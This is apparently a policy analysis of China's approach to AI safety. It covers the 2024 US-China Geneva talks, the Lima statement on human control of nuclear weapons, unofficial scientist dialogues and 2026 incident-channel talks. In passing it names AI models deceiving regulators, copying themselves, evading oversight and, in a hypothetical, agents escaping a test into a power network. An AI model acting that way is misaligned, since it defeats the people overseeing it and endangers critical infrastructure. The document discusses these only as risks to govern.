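| 2021 | Gao Wen and colleagues | Paper on catastrophic risk from self-improving AGI |
| September 2021 | MOST's expert committee | AI must always be under human control |
| July 2023 | Zhang Jun | Warning to the Security Council about runaway AI |
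| October 2023 | Xi | Human control in the Global AI Governance Initiative |
| November 2023 | Chinese government | Endorsement of the Bletchley Declaration |
| January and March 2024 | Li Qiang; Wang Yi | Remarks on human control |
| February 2024 | TC260 | Warning about deception and self-replication |
| 14 May 2024 | American and Chinese officials | Geneva talks |
| July 2024 | Central Committee | Clause on AI safety oversight |
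| September 2024 | TC260 | Framework 1.0 |
| January 2025 | Ding Xuexiang | Warning at Davos about reckless competition |
| July 2026 | Xi | Call for better measures against loss of control |

Concern about keeping AI under human control was public in China before the talks, and Xi had endorsed it. The delegates in Geneva apparently did not voice it forcefully. After the talks, the Party wrote AI safety into its domestic programme, and TC260 became explicit about how control might be lost.

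Ding, who heads the Party commission that MOST serves, said at Davos that reckless competition among countries would produce a "gray rhino", meaning a large and obvious danger that people ignore, and that AI could prove to be a "Pandora's Box". Like Fu Ying, he blamed rivalry between states, and he proposed robust rules under the United Nations. Senior officials spoke this way at the UN and Davos while their delegates showed little enthusiasm for an American agenda. This is much as Sullivan's second explanation would predict, since the officials were readier to discuss the danger on terms that Washington had not set. The record is also consistent with the delegates lacking authority, since their superiors went further than they did.

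In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could threaten China's critical infrastructure. A warning like this can reflect serious fear of AI, but mainly of its use by American hackers rather than of machines escaping control.

### Applications, political control or AGI

Sceptics think that Beijing wanted to use AI and control its political output, and that talk of catastrophe was marginal. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) makes part of this case, arguing that the Party's political goals remain central to its AI plans and that parts of the state's idea of safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies".

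The sceptics' best evidence is how regulators spent their time. In July 2024, Sheehan learned from Chinese entrepreneurs in Shanghai that the CAC was constantly testing their models and changing, daily or weekly, what content it would not accept. There is no comparable account of officials testing those models for dangerous behaviour. Two years later, Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found the authorities still focused primarily on information security and content, rather than on catastrophic misuse or loss of control. Chinese laboratories generally treated safety as compliance. Several people at the conference also argued that American chip controls made safety worse by leaving companies with less computing power for testing. Companies that want chips have an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible, since thorough tests use a lot of computing power.

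Johnson (2025) argues the opposite in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, a paper for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank. He says that the pursuit of AGI is a top-priority state project, and that it is a mistake to call Chinese policy pragmatic or application-first. In his view, Beijing treats the pursuit of AGI and the spread of AI through the economy as two parts of one strategy. Wide use brings growth and political legitimacy, he argues, while breakthroughs would give China AGI that foreigners could not withhold.

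His strongest evidence comes from local governments. In 2020 the Beijing city government and MOST backed a new institute for general AI to build agents with the core cognitive abilities of humans. In May 2023 the city published measures that included "exploring new paths toward AGI", along with funds for research on large models. Inner Mongolia and Anhui held competitions in general AI that December.

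The case is weaker for the central government. Johnson concedes that Xi did not use the term AGI in his 2018 speech to the Politburo, but says the speech presupposed the ambition. He also cites a June 2025 MIIT meeting about "general large models", but this is an ordinary name for models with many uses, and the officials discussed them as tools for manufacturing. The most important document he cites, the State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025, is mostly about using AI in science, industry and public services, and he describes the capabilities in it as "AGI-adjacent". Much of his argument depends on the word *tongyong*, which can mean either "general" in the sense of AGI or "general-purpose".

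Still, he shows that parts of the Chinese state, including MOST, wanted AGI well before Geneva. This supports Remler's doubts that China was indifferent to AGI. But either view suggests that China would have little enthusiasm for limits on frontier models, because a government interested only in applications would find them irrelevant and one that wanted AGI would be held back by them.

### What China built and what it required

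In August 2024, Sheehan suggested two signs to look for in judging whether the leaders were serious: new or strengthened institutions devoted to frontier safety, particularly a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, and rules requiring developers to test for certain risks.

The institution came within six months, in February 2025, when Chinese organisations launched the China AI Safety and Development Association. According to the Carnegie Endowment, it describes itself as China's counterpart to those institutes. Its leaders include Yao, Xue and Zeng, so the scientists who had been giving the warnings now had an organisation through which to give them. Its more modest Chinese name translates as the China AI Development and Safety Research Network, which puts development first and does not suggest an official regulator. That July, *Special Edition* by Concordia AI reported,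 the Association hosted the World AI Conference's first plenary session on safety, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned about chemical, biological and nuclear misuse.

TC260's new working group on AI safety is a less visible change but may have more effect. TC260 formed it in 2026 with Zhou Bowen as chair, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. His deputies come from bodies including MIIT's think tank and a research institute of the police ministry. At the first meeting, in March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". TC260 writes the tests that support China's binding rules, so Zhou, a scientist who had wanted more safety research in 2024, now had a hand in drafting them.

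The monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety also rose, by roughly 60 per cent from June 2025 to April 2026, according to Concordia AI figures reported by The Korea Times. The number of papers reflects the interests of researchers and their funders, and is weak evidence of what ministers thought. Without a figure for all Chinese AI papers, it is also unclear whether safety gained a larger share of the work. Concordia AI's earlier count, which ran from April 2023 to the month of the Geneva talks, included only studies of frontier models and found little work on interpreting how they function.

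The companies did less. Concordia found that only five of China's ten leading developers had published safety test results with even one model release over the past year. Concordia works in China and promotes cooperation on safety, which makes a finding so unflattering to Chinese companies more credible. MIIT's think tank has tested Chinese models and found high risks in some, but according to the newsletter ChinAI, most of the think tank's published results are anonymous, so customers cannot tell which companies to avoid.

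Sheehan's other sign, compulsory testing, had not appeared by September 2026. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law mentioned AI ethics, risk monitoring and safety oversight, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found that it created no new binding obligations for developers. In May 2026 the CAC and two other agencies issued a policy on AI agents, in which they named "operational loss of control" as a risk and told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and reversing improper behaviour. The Straits Times version of a Reuters report calls the policy guidelines, while The Standard's version, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, calls it rules. The Standard adds that China has begun to draft a mandatory national standard for agent safety.

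Guidance can have some force in China before it becomes law. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar, told state television that regulators could judge companies against TC260's framework, according to 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). They would need evidence about the companies' models to do so, but Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre of the CAC, admitted the same week that regular professional testing of models' safeguards was still lacking, as 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) reported.

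China's domestic rules are weaker evidence of its leaders' sincerity than they seem. By September 2026 Xi had spoken publicly about loss of control and TC260 had described real cases of it, yet no Chinese rule required models to pass a test for it. The lack of such a test in May 2024 therefore does not show that officials did not believe in the danger then.

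## The 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons

Six months after the Geneva talks, Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and stated that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the two governments' only bilateral agreement on a specific danger of AI in 2023 or 2024. How they reached it, and how little it required of them, help in judging the rival explanations of the Geneva talks.

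### The wording in Lima

The White House and the Chinese Foreign Ministry published separate readouts of the meeting between Biden and Xi in Lima on 16 November 2024, and the two leaders did not sign a joint document. Both readouts refer to "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Foreign Ministry's English text appears in Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima*. Officials presumably agreed on this wording in advance, since it is identical in both readouts. The rest of what the two governments published about AI differs.

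| Subject | White House | Chinese Foreign Ministry, in English |
|---|---|---|
| AI in general | The leaders affirmed the need to address the risks of AI systems, improve AI safety and cooperation, and promote AI for good | The leaders affirmed the need for more international cooperation and to promote AI for good; nothing on risks or safety |
| Nuclear weapons | They "affirmed" the need for human control | They "stressed" the need for human control |
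| Other military AI | They stressed the need to weigh the risks and develop it in a "prudent and responsible manner" | Nothing |

The Chinese readout of the Woodside meeting had also omitted the words "risk" and "safety" from its description of the AI talks. By the Lima meeting, the Party had put AI safety oversight into its own programme, so Beijing probably did not object to the idea. Beijing may not have wanted to be seen endorsing an American agenda, or the White House may have credited Xi with more than he said.

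The nuclear point is less prominent in the Chinese-language report by the Xinhua journalists Han and Yang, where it is the last clause of a long sentence about AI governance, after the two countries' UN resolutions and the need for cooperation. The Chinese wording is also ambiguous. It can mean that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, as in the English, or that the two countries should keep to a decision that humans control the use of these weapons. The second reading would describe existing policy, although "maintain" in the English suggests much the same.

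The sentence on nuclear weapons in the two English readouts does not mention AI, so readers have to infer the connection from the sentences before it. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), a short English item on the Chinese government's website, made the connection explicit by adding "instead of AI".

Later descriptions tend to make the statement sound broader than it was. The Los Angeles Times reported that both sides had agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which covers all the people, procedures and machines through which a state decides on and orders the use of nuclear weapons. The leaders had mentioned only the decision to use them. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, linked the two countries' affirmation to the development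 of military AI, which only the American readout mentions.

### What the statement leaves out

According to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a paper from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, nuclear command systems are also used to watch for attacks, plan strikes, manage forces and carry out orders. Under the Lima wording, either country could use AI for any of these tasks. Software could classify a flash seen by a satellite as a missile launch, or choose targets and recommend a strike, as long as a person gave the order.

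Both militaries were interested in these uses. The Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, reproduces a comparison by researcher Alice Saltini, who found that American, Chinese and Russian sources all emphasise AI's value in supporting command decisions. American sources call for better warning and assessment of attacks, and Chinese sources for better strategic early warning. The Foundation points out that more accurate warning could prevent a launch based on a false alarm, so a ban on these uses would not clearly make anyone safer.

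France, the United Kingdom and the United States had already made a broader promise in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022). They undertook to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" covers at least some early warning and targeting advice. They also promised procedures that would give leaders enough time to gather information and consider what to do in a crisis. The Lima statement has no equivalent of the wording on "informing and executing" or of the promise about time.

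The statement also leaves out conventional weapons, although the sources who spoke to Patrick and colleagues before the Woodside summit had expected a pledge on armed drones as well. The two governments have similar reasons to avoid such a pledge. SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, found that China and the United States were among the few states that insisted on limiting the 2025 UN talks on autonomous weapons to "lethal" systems. China's own definition is even narrower. As Breaking Defense explains, it covers only weapons that no human oversees and nobody can switch off after release, so Beijing can support a ban that would affect almost nothing an army is likely to build.

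Finally, the statement includes no means of verification. Neither government promised to publish its procedures, show them to the other or define "human control". Verifying compliance would be hard even if both governments wanted it. Sullivan wrote in Mint that inspectors can detect the signatures of missiles and warheads, but that it is much harder to count algorithms or find out everything one of them can do. States also keep their nuclear command systems isolated and secret, partly to protect them from attack.

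### A system that would comply

Suppose a rival's long-range missiles need 30 minutes to arrive. Satellites see the launch at minute 2, radars confirm it at minute 12, and officers brief the president at minute 15. If he wants to fire his own land-based missiles before they are destroyed, he must give the order by minute 25, which leaves him ten minutes to decide.

His government then installs an AI system that combines satellite data with intercepted messages and the estimated positions of the rival's submarines. At minute 3 it reports a 92 per cent probability that an attack is under way. It also predicts that a submarine will destroy the president's command post at minute 9, recommends a list of targets, and displays a deadline of minute 7. The president now has four minutes to decide, and the deadline will pass before any radar has confirmed the launch.

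These figures are invented, but the arrangement would satisfy the wording of the Lima statement, because the president makes the decision and can refuse. Yet he has four minutes to decide instead of ten, because of a prediction he cannot check. There have been few real nuclear crises to train such a system on, and RSIS warns that a system that does well in simulations may produce false alarms in use. It adds that people under pressure may rely too heavily on a machine's advice because it looks more objective than an officer's.

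Faster analysis does not have to shorten the time for a decision. If the same software only helped officers brief the president at minute 6, and he kept the old deadline, he would have 19 minutes to decide. The danger comes from letting the system's forecast set the deadline. Critics could object to that by citing the 2022 promise to allow leaders sufficient time, but not by citing the Lima statement.

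### More than a year of bargaining

The United States was interested in such a statement before the Woodside summit of November 2023. Bonnie Glaser, a China specialist at the German Marshall Fund, told Breaking Defense before the summit that the White House wanted to engage China on limiting AI in nuclear command and control. Joe Wang, a former National Security Council staff official, called the subject the "lowest-hanging fruit" because "even the craziest dictator can probably agree". Two sources told the South China Morning Post that a pledge was coming. After the summit, Asia Times wrote that there was no clear sign the two countries were near a joint declaration.

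On 2 May 2024, twelve days before the Geneva talks, the State Department official Paul Dean said publicly that Washington would welcome a statement from China and Russia matching the Western one (The Japan Times, 2024). Fox News' *State Department wants China, Russia to declare AI won't control nuclear weapons* quotes his explanation of the American commitment: "We would never defer a decision on nuclear employment to AI." According to the Arms Control Association's *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals*, Beijing was not responding at that time to American ideas for reducing nuclear risks more generally.

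In late August, Sullivan and Wang Yi agreed in Beijing to hold a second round of AI talks, according to The Phnom Penh Post's *US, China agree to expand military talks, continue AI cooperation*. That round did not take place before Lima, so officials probably settled the nuclear wording through another channel, perhaps the one between Sullivan and Wang.

Sullivan later wrote that the statement took more than a year to negotiate. If so, work on it had begun by the time of Woodside, which would explain the early reports of a pledge. He is the only source for the length of the negotiation, and he has an interest in presenting the result as hard-won. But Dean's appeal shows that Washington still did not have what it wanted in May 2024. When reporters in Lima asked whether China had changed its position, Sullivan replied, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside" (White House, *On-the-Record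 Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024). He would not say what had caused the change.

In Mint, he gave two reasons for the delay. China was generally sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so a Chinese agreement with Washington would expose a difference between Beijing and Moscow. The second reason is plausible, since Russia voted in 2025 against the UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, arguing that the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves first.

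Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, says the two governments launched a working group on nuclear command and control in 2024. He mentions it only in passing and does not say who belonged to it or when it met. No other source is known to confirm it. The White House's Lima readout lists several military channels that had resumed over the previous year, but no such group, and Sullivan does not mention one in his Lima remarks or his article. The group may have been confidential, or Kimmel may mean the officials who worked on the Lima wording. Without a second account, his claim is weak evidence that the two sides had begun regular technical talks on the subject.

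### China and other agreements on military AI

The Lima statement came in the middle of a series of international texts on military AI, which China sometimes supported and sometimes did not.

| Date | Text | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Call to action, from a summit in The Hague on responsible military AI | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| February 2023, later revised | Political declaration on responsible military use of AI and autonomy | Did not join | Wrote it |
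| November 2023 | UN resolution asking for states' views on autonomous weapons | Abstained | In favour |
| September 2024 | Blueprint for Action, from the second summit, in Seoul | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| November 2024 | Lima statement | Affirmed | Affirmed |
| December 2025 | UN resolution on AI in nuclear command | Abstained | Against |

Tong Zhao, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told Breaking Defense that China was trying to counterbalance American efforts to set standards for military AI. He said China often resisted endorsing "responsible" practices because it considered the word political and too vague. This may be why the Chinese readout from Lima lacks the American readout's sentence about developing military AI responsibly. But the word was not always an obstacle, since China had endorsed the document from the summit at The Hague even though the summit's title included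 "responsible."

The Seoul summit is the hardest case to reconcile with Xi's affirmation of human control over nuclear weapons in Lima two months later. About 60 of the roughly 100 countries present endorsed the summit's non-binding document, which included a promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control, according to GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* (2024). China did not endorse it, which led to headlines such as Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024).

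The reversal was smaller than those headlines suggest. China turned down a long document on many military uses of AI, which does not show that it objected to the nuclear clause. That clause also closely followed the broad Western wording of 2022, whereas the Lima statement mentioned only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Beijing may also have preferred an agreement between two presidents to joining 60 countries at a summit hosted by an American ally.

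China's caution was common among nuclear powers. The General Assembly adopted its resolution in December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, the United Nations reported. The resolution demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, and urges nuclear states to publish policies affirming this. No nuclear-armed state voted for it. The three Western nuclear powers opposed it despite their own promise of 2022. According to RSIS, they did so because it did not reflect the possible benefits of AI in these systems, and China abstained for similar reasons. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, links the American vote to the Trump administration's general opposition to international controls on AI. By then, China's public position on the subject was slightly less hostile than that of the United States.

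### What the agreement was worth

Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that the Lima statement was "a breaking of the seal" that showed the two countries could do something about AI together. In Lima he had described it as a basic principle they could build on. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), from Sandia National Laboratories, an American government laboratory, also treats the statement as a foundation for official talks on military AI.

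McGuire, the former official who favours pressure on China, calls the statement sensible and important but thinks it proves little about harder agreements. He considers nuclear weapons "likely a class of one", the only military capability for which both countries would willingly give up the advantages of AI. He argues that an agreement on AI safety would probably constrain China's development of AI, which China is far less likely to accept.

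A harsher critic could say that neither country gave up anything by making the statement, since Sullivan said in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing control of nuclear weapons to AI. Both countries also had strong reasons to keep humans in control even without the statement. The Chinese Communist Party insists on commanding its army, so it is unlikely to let software start a nuclear war, and an American president would be no more willing. Verification matters less for a promise that both sides want to keep, but such a promise is also weak evidence of how either side would behave when restraint was against its interests.

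McGuire's assessment of what the statement contains is more convincing than Sullivan's, but Sullivan is right that agreeing to it was somewhat difficult for China diplomatically. China had to agree publicly with Washington on a subject where Russia objected, a few months after appearing unresponsive on nuclear risk. Sullivan's larger hope that more would follow was never fairly tested. VOV World's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* noted at the time that further talks were uncertain, and Sullivan says the incoming Trump administration was not much interested in continuing them. The pause after January 2025 is therefore not evidence of Chinese reluctance.

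Xi complained about chip controls in Lima too. In the Chinese readout, he called China's right to development a red line and criticised the American policy of "small yard, high fences", Washington's phrase for strict controls on a few technologies. Biden defended the controls, according to Sullivan, and Xi affirmed the nuclear principle anyway. This counts against the claim, made in the dispute over Geneva, that Beijing would not deal with AI risks until Washington relaxed the controls. A milder version of Center's explanation remains plausible, since a government that bargains for advantage can still agree to something that requires it to give up little.

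The agreement also fits the view that Chinese officials found the risk of losing control of AI abstract. Nobody needs to believe in AGI to see why a machine should not launch a nuclear missile, since even a faulty conventional program could do it by mistake. Xi's consent therefore does not show that he or his officials had accepted American warnings about frontier AI. But if doubt about the danger had been the only obstacle, they should have accepted such an obvious principle quickly.

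Suspicion explains the delay better. Officials who feared a trap might have accepted the sentence only after narrowing it to the decision to use nuclear weapons. But concern for Russia could also have caused the delay, or Beijing could have saved the concession for a meeting between the presidents. Whatever the cause, a year of bargaining over one sentence suggests that sending better-informed scientists would not have been enough to produce an agreement in Geneva.

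Xi agreed to the statement himself in Lima, with Wang Yi present, which supports the view that the Geneva delegates lacked authority. A Foreign Ministry department head, unlike Xi, could hardly have made a new commitment about China's nuclear forces.

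## What further talks could achieve

According to Sullivan, the single sentence on nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima took more than a year to negotiate. People who have dealt with China on AI disagree about whether further talks would be worth the effort. Some expect more talks to produce useful information and a few narrow agreements, while others expect Beijing to stall and concede little. Still others think only unofficial talks can reach technical detail.

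### The dispute over talking

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) use history to argue for talks. Like the American official who briefed reporters before Geneva, they cite the Cold War. They add that cooperation between rivals usually begins with a long period of dialogue, in which each side learns what the other wants.

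Kimmel, the former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, has more modest hopes. He considers a treaty unlikely in the near term and would begin with easy exchanges of information on dangers that both governments want to avoid. He also describes the view of hawks, who believe that Beijing has every incentive to concede very little and that long negotiations suit China because they postpone changes to a status quo it likes.

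Kimmel rejects the hawks' conclusion, but much of his evidence supports it. In 2015 Xi agreed with the Obama administration that neither government would knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets. The agreement soon broke down, partly because it depended on intent, which neither side trusted the other to judge. In 2023, when a Chinese balloon drifted over the United States, the American defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a crisis hotline, and the Chinese military did not connect the call. Kimmel adds that both governments may want to talk without acting, because a dialogue fills out a thin summit statement and makes them look responsible.

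The argument that talks cause delay is weaker than the argument about broken promises, because it needs an example of something the talks have delayed. Washington tightened chip controls, the obvious candidate, four weeks before the Woodside summit in 2023. It tightened them again on 16 November 2026, three days before Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Talks could still do harm if either government put off its own safety rules while waiting for joint ones.

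### The unofficial dialogues of 2023 and 2024

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, which brings together security scholars and former officials, is the longest-running test of the third view. MacCarthy and Schonander believe it helped to prepare the Geneva talks. Even if it did, its influence was limited, since the two delegations still arrived with different ideas of what the meeting was for.

Companies took part in a second channel. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met experts from Tsinghua and other Chinese state-backed institutions in Geneva in July and October 2023. A negotiator told the newspaper that the White House and officials in Britain and China had known about the meetings in advance. The participants discussed the risks of the technology and investment in safety research but published no agreement.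 Officials in Washington and Beijing could therefore have heard what was said months before their governments met in Geneva in May 2024, though nobody has shown that the delegates to that meeting did.

The third channel, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, published the most. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin convened it, and most of the participants were scientists. They met three times in the period:

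- At Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023, they called for coordinated global action on AI safety. They wanted governments to register the most capable models and developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.
- In Beijing, in March 2024, they proposed red lines that no AI system should cross. As Siddiqui and colleagues report, these included copying itself autonomously and deceiving regulators.
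- In Venice, in September 2024, they asked countries to set up national authorities that could respond to AI incidents and work together in an emergency.

The Beijing statement is good evidence that unofficial talks can produce agreement on technical details. Two months before the Geneva meeting, Chinese and Western scientists had agreed in writing on specific AI behaviours that would show a loss of control. Neither government's summary of Geneva mentions any of them. The scientists could go further because they had no instructions to follow and nothing to bargain with, but for the same reasons their agreement did not bind anyone.

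It is harder to establish whether the red lines reached the Chinese government. Xue Lan, who had led MOST's committee on AI governance, signed the Beijing statement, so the ministry could easily have learned of it. TC260's September 2024 framework described some of the same dangers, but TC260 had already warned companies about deception and self-replication in February, before the scientists met in Beijing. Many of the same people advise Chinese ministries and attend international meetings, so the ideas could have passed from the scientists to the government or from the government to the scientists.

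Unofficial visitors occasionally speak with Xi directly. Siddiqui and colleagues mention that Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, discussed AI with him in 2023 and stressed the need for high-level cooperation on its risks. Kissinger died that November. A conversation with a leader can put a subject on his agenda, but it can't settle how two governments would test a model.

By 2026 there were many more such meetings. Kimmel cites Concordia AI's count of 12 unofficial dialogues on AI safety between China and the West. Through these dialogues, both sides gain people who know the arguments and each other. But scholars can't promise that a ministry will answer the telephone during an incident, so the governments would have to arrange that themselves.

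### A poll of negotiators and a comparison of documents

Kimmel asked two groups of experts what an official dialogue on AI safety could accomplish. The first had taken part in official US-China dialogues under Obama, Trump or Biden. The second was working on unofficial dialogues about AI safety. Each person rated twelve possible topics from 1 to 5 on two questions:

1. Feasibility, meaning the chance that talks between the governments could lead to meaningful progress.
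2. Value, meaning how much the topic matters for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation on the topics would be valuable, but they differed over its feasibility. The veterans of official talks rated only two topics above 50 per cent: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to fix weaknesses in the open-source software on which much of the internet depends. The people from unofficial dialogues were more optimistic about nearly every topic and also thought the topics more urgent.

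Four topics ranked highest when Kimmel combined feasibility with value: AI's contribution to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats; biosecurity controls on models; risks from non-state actors, such as terrorists; and renewed talks on nuclear risk. He notes that the first three can be discussed in technical terms and that the two governments' interests in them generally align.

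Kimmel does not say how many people answered the poll, so a few respondents may have decided which topics passed 50 per cent. He also does not explain how he converted the five-point ratings into percentages. If 1 stood for no chance and 5 for certainty, any average above 3 would count as better than even, but other conversions would give a different list. He conducted the poll before the September 2026 summit, so the respondents did not know that the two governments were about to agree on an incident channel.

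The gap between the groups has two plausible causes. The veterans have watched Beijing cancel dialogues over Taiwan and ignore a crisis line, and they know that ministries accept little of what is proposed in talks. They may also be generalising from trade and military disputes to a technical subject they know less well. The unofficial group knows the technology and meets the Chinese participants who are most interested in safety, so it may overestimate what those participants can persuade their government to do. The veterans' experience is more relevant to judging what Beijing would accept.

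Talks may be worthwhile even if the hawks are right to be pessimistic. A topic with a 40 per cent chance of progress is well worth a two-day meeting if the danger is serious and the meeting has few drawbacks. The hawks need to show that talks have significant drawbacks as well as a low chance of success.

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for promising topics by comparing 44 policy and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, which they collected in April 2024 and read in the original languages. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country told its own people. They extracted 430 passages and sorted them by type of risk and type of governance, using a scheme adapted from CSET. Two researchers independently judged whether the two countries' views on each subject overlapped strongly, moderately or weakly, and settled disagreements by discussion.

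The analysis was finished in June, so it describes the common ground that existed when the delegations met in Geneva. It found strong overlap on two risks, unreliable systems and a lack of transparency towards users, and on two approaches, using AI to improve safety and consulting a range of stakeholders. Overlap was moderate on dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, model evaluations and outside audits, and weak on privacy and liability.

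The table sets the topics that did best in the poll beside the nearest results from the documents.

| Topic | Kimmel's poll | Siddiqui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear risk | Above 50% feasible for the veterans; among the four leaders overall | No matching category |
| Repairing open-source software with AI | Above 50% feasible for the veterans | Strong overlap on using AI to improve safety |
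| AI help with chemical, biological and similar weapons | Among the four leaders overall | Moderate overlap on dangerous capabilities, stronger on these weapons |
| Biosecurity controls on models | Among the four leaders overall | Part of the same category; American documents mention biology more often |
| Non-state actors | Among the four leaders overall | No matching category |
| Transparency and reliability | Not among the topics he singles out | Strong overlap |

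The two countries' interests match best on software repair. Biden's executive order on AI told two departments to try using AI to find and fix flaws in government systems, and a 2023 paper by Tencent recommended using AI to predict attacks. Both countries therefore had their own reasons to want this before anyone proposed it for talks. But the same models can also be used to find flaws to exploit, and Kimmel warns that a joint effort would need close cooperation.

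The comparison of documents is weaker evidence about governments than its size suggests. About 85 per cent of the American passages come from the executive branch, compared with roughly a third of the Chinese ones. Chinese companies supplied nearly half of the Chinese passages, so some of the overlap is between the US government and companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. Biden's order, which provided much of the American material, has since been rescinded. Siddiqui also works for the Safe AI Forum, which runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety and has an interest in finding promising subjects for talks.

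The two sides may also use similar words for different ideas. Siddiqui and colleagues found that CAICT, MIIT's think tank, tested models for dangerous chemicals as a type of illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. The American documents focused on how much an AI model would add to what a would-be attacker could already do. Two officials could agree that chemical weapons were a shared concern, then discover that one meant filtering a model's output and the other meant testing how much it would help an attacker. A technical meeting would be useful for this reason, though it might have to start with more basic questions than the Americans wanted to discuss. On models that copy themselves or evade human oversight, the researchers found some Chinese concern but far more discussion in American documents, which is consistent with Sullivan's account of Geneva.

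### The lapse of 2025 and the summits of 2026

The second round of official talks that Sullivan and Wang Yi had agreed on in August 2024 never took place. Trump returned to office in January 2025, and his officials avoided the language of safety. Siddiqui and colleagues quote Vice-President JD Vance's statement that "the AI future will not be won by hand-wringing about safety". This fits Sullivan's report that the new administration had little interest in continuing the talks. Siddiqui and colleagues also note that the administration kept up contact with Beijing through the Treasury.

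Trump and Xi revived the idea at their summit in Beijing in May 2026. The Chinese Foreign Ministry said they had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to an AFP report in TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the two countries would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. This aim was narrower than the Biden administration's and easier for China, because Beijing would be helping to restrain criminals and terrorists rather than its own developers. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua told AFP that discussing chip exports in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere.

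The first round took place in September, when Bessent and He Lifeng, the vice-premier who leads China's trade negotiations, met at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters to prepare for Xi's visit to Washington. Infostart's *Az AI-biztonságról is egyeztetett Kína és Amerika a csütörtöki Trump–Hszi csúcs előtt* (2026) reports that the Americans proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. It also cites Reuters as saying that the two sides did not discuss American controls on AI chips or chipmaking equipment. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry confirmed the AI dialogue was part of the economic and trade consultations.

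In Geneva, China had protested about chips without listing its commerce ministry among the participants. In New York, the officials who handle trade disputes discussed AI but reportedly did not discuss chips. The talks kept the two subjects separate, but the same officials handled both and could easily connect them later. The omission of chips doesn't show that China had dropped its demand, because the Americans may have refused to discuss it.

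After the Washington summit later that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews, quotes the two texts, which both describe the purpose as exchanging views on "risks and benefits". The American text uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese text uses "AI". The American text also promises another exchange "by November", while the Chinese text says "in November".

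### Shenzhen and the November round

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the dialogue in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi were to meet during a summit of Pacific economies, would be used to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The channel was not yet working. People briefed on the preparations told Reuters that the two governments still relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials (VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026).

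They also had to decide what the channel was for. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash, and who would sit at each end. These questions matter more than the announcement. If American AI agents escaped a test and entered a Chinese power company's network, a Chinese official would want to know whether the United States was attacking, and an American official would need a way to prove that it wasn't. Unless the two governments had agreed on what evidence to accept, such as records of what the agents were told to do, the American official could only offer an assurance, which an attacker would offer too.

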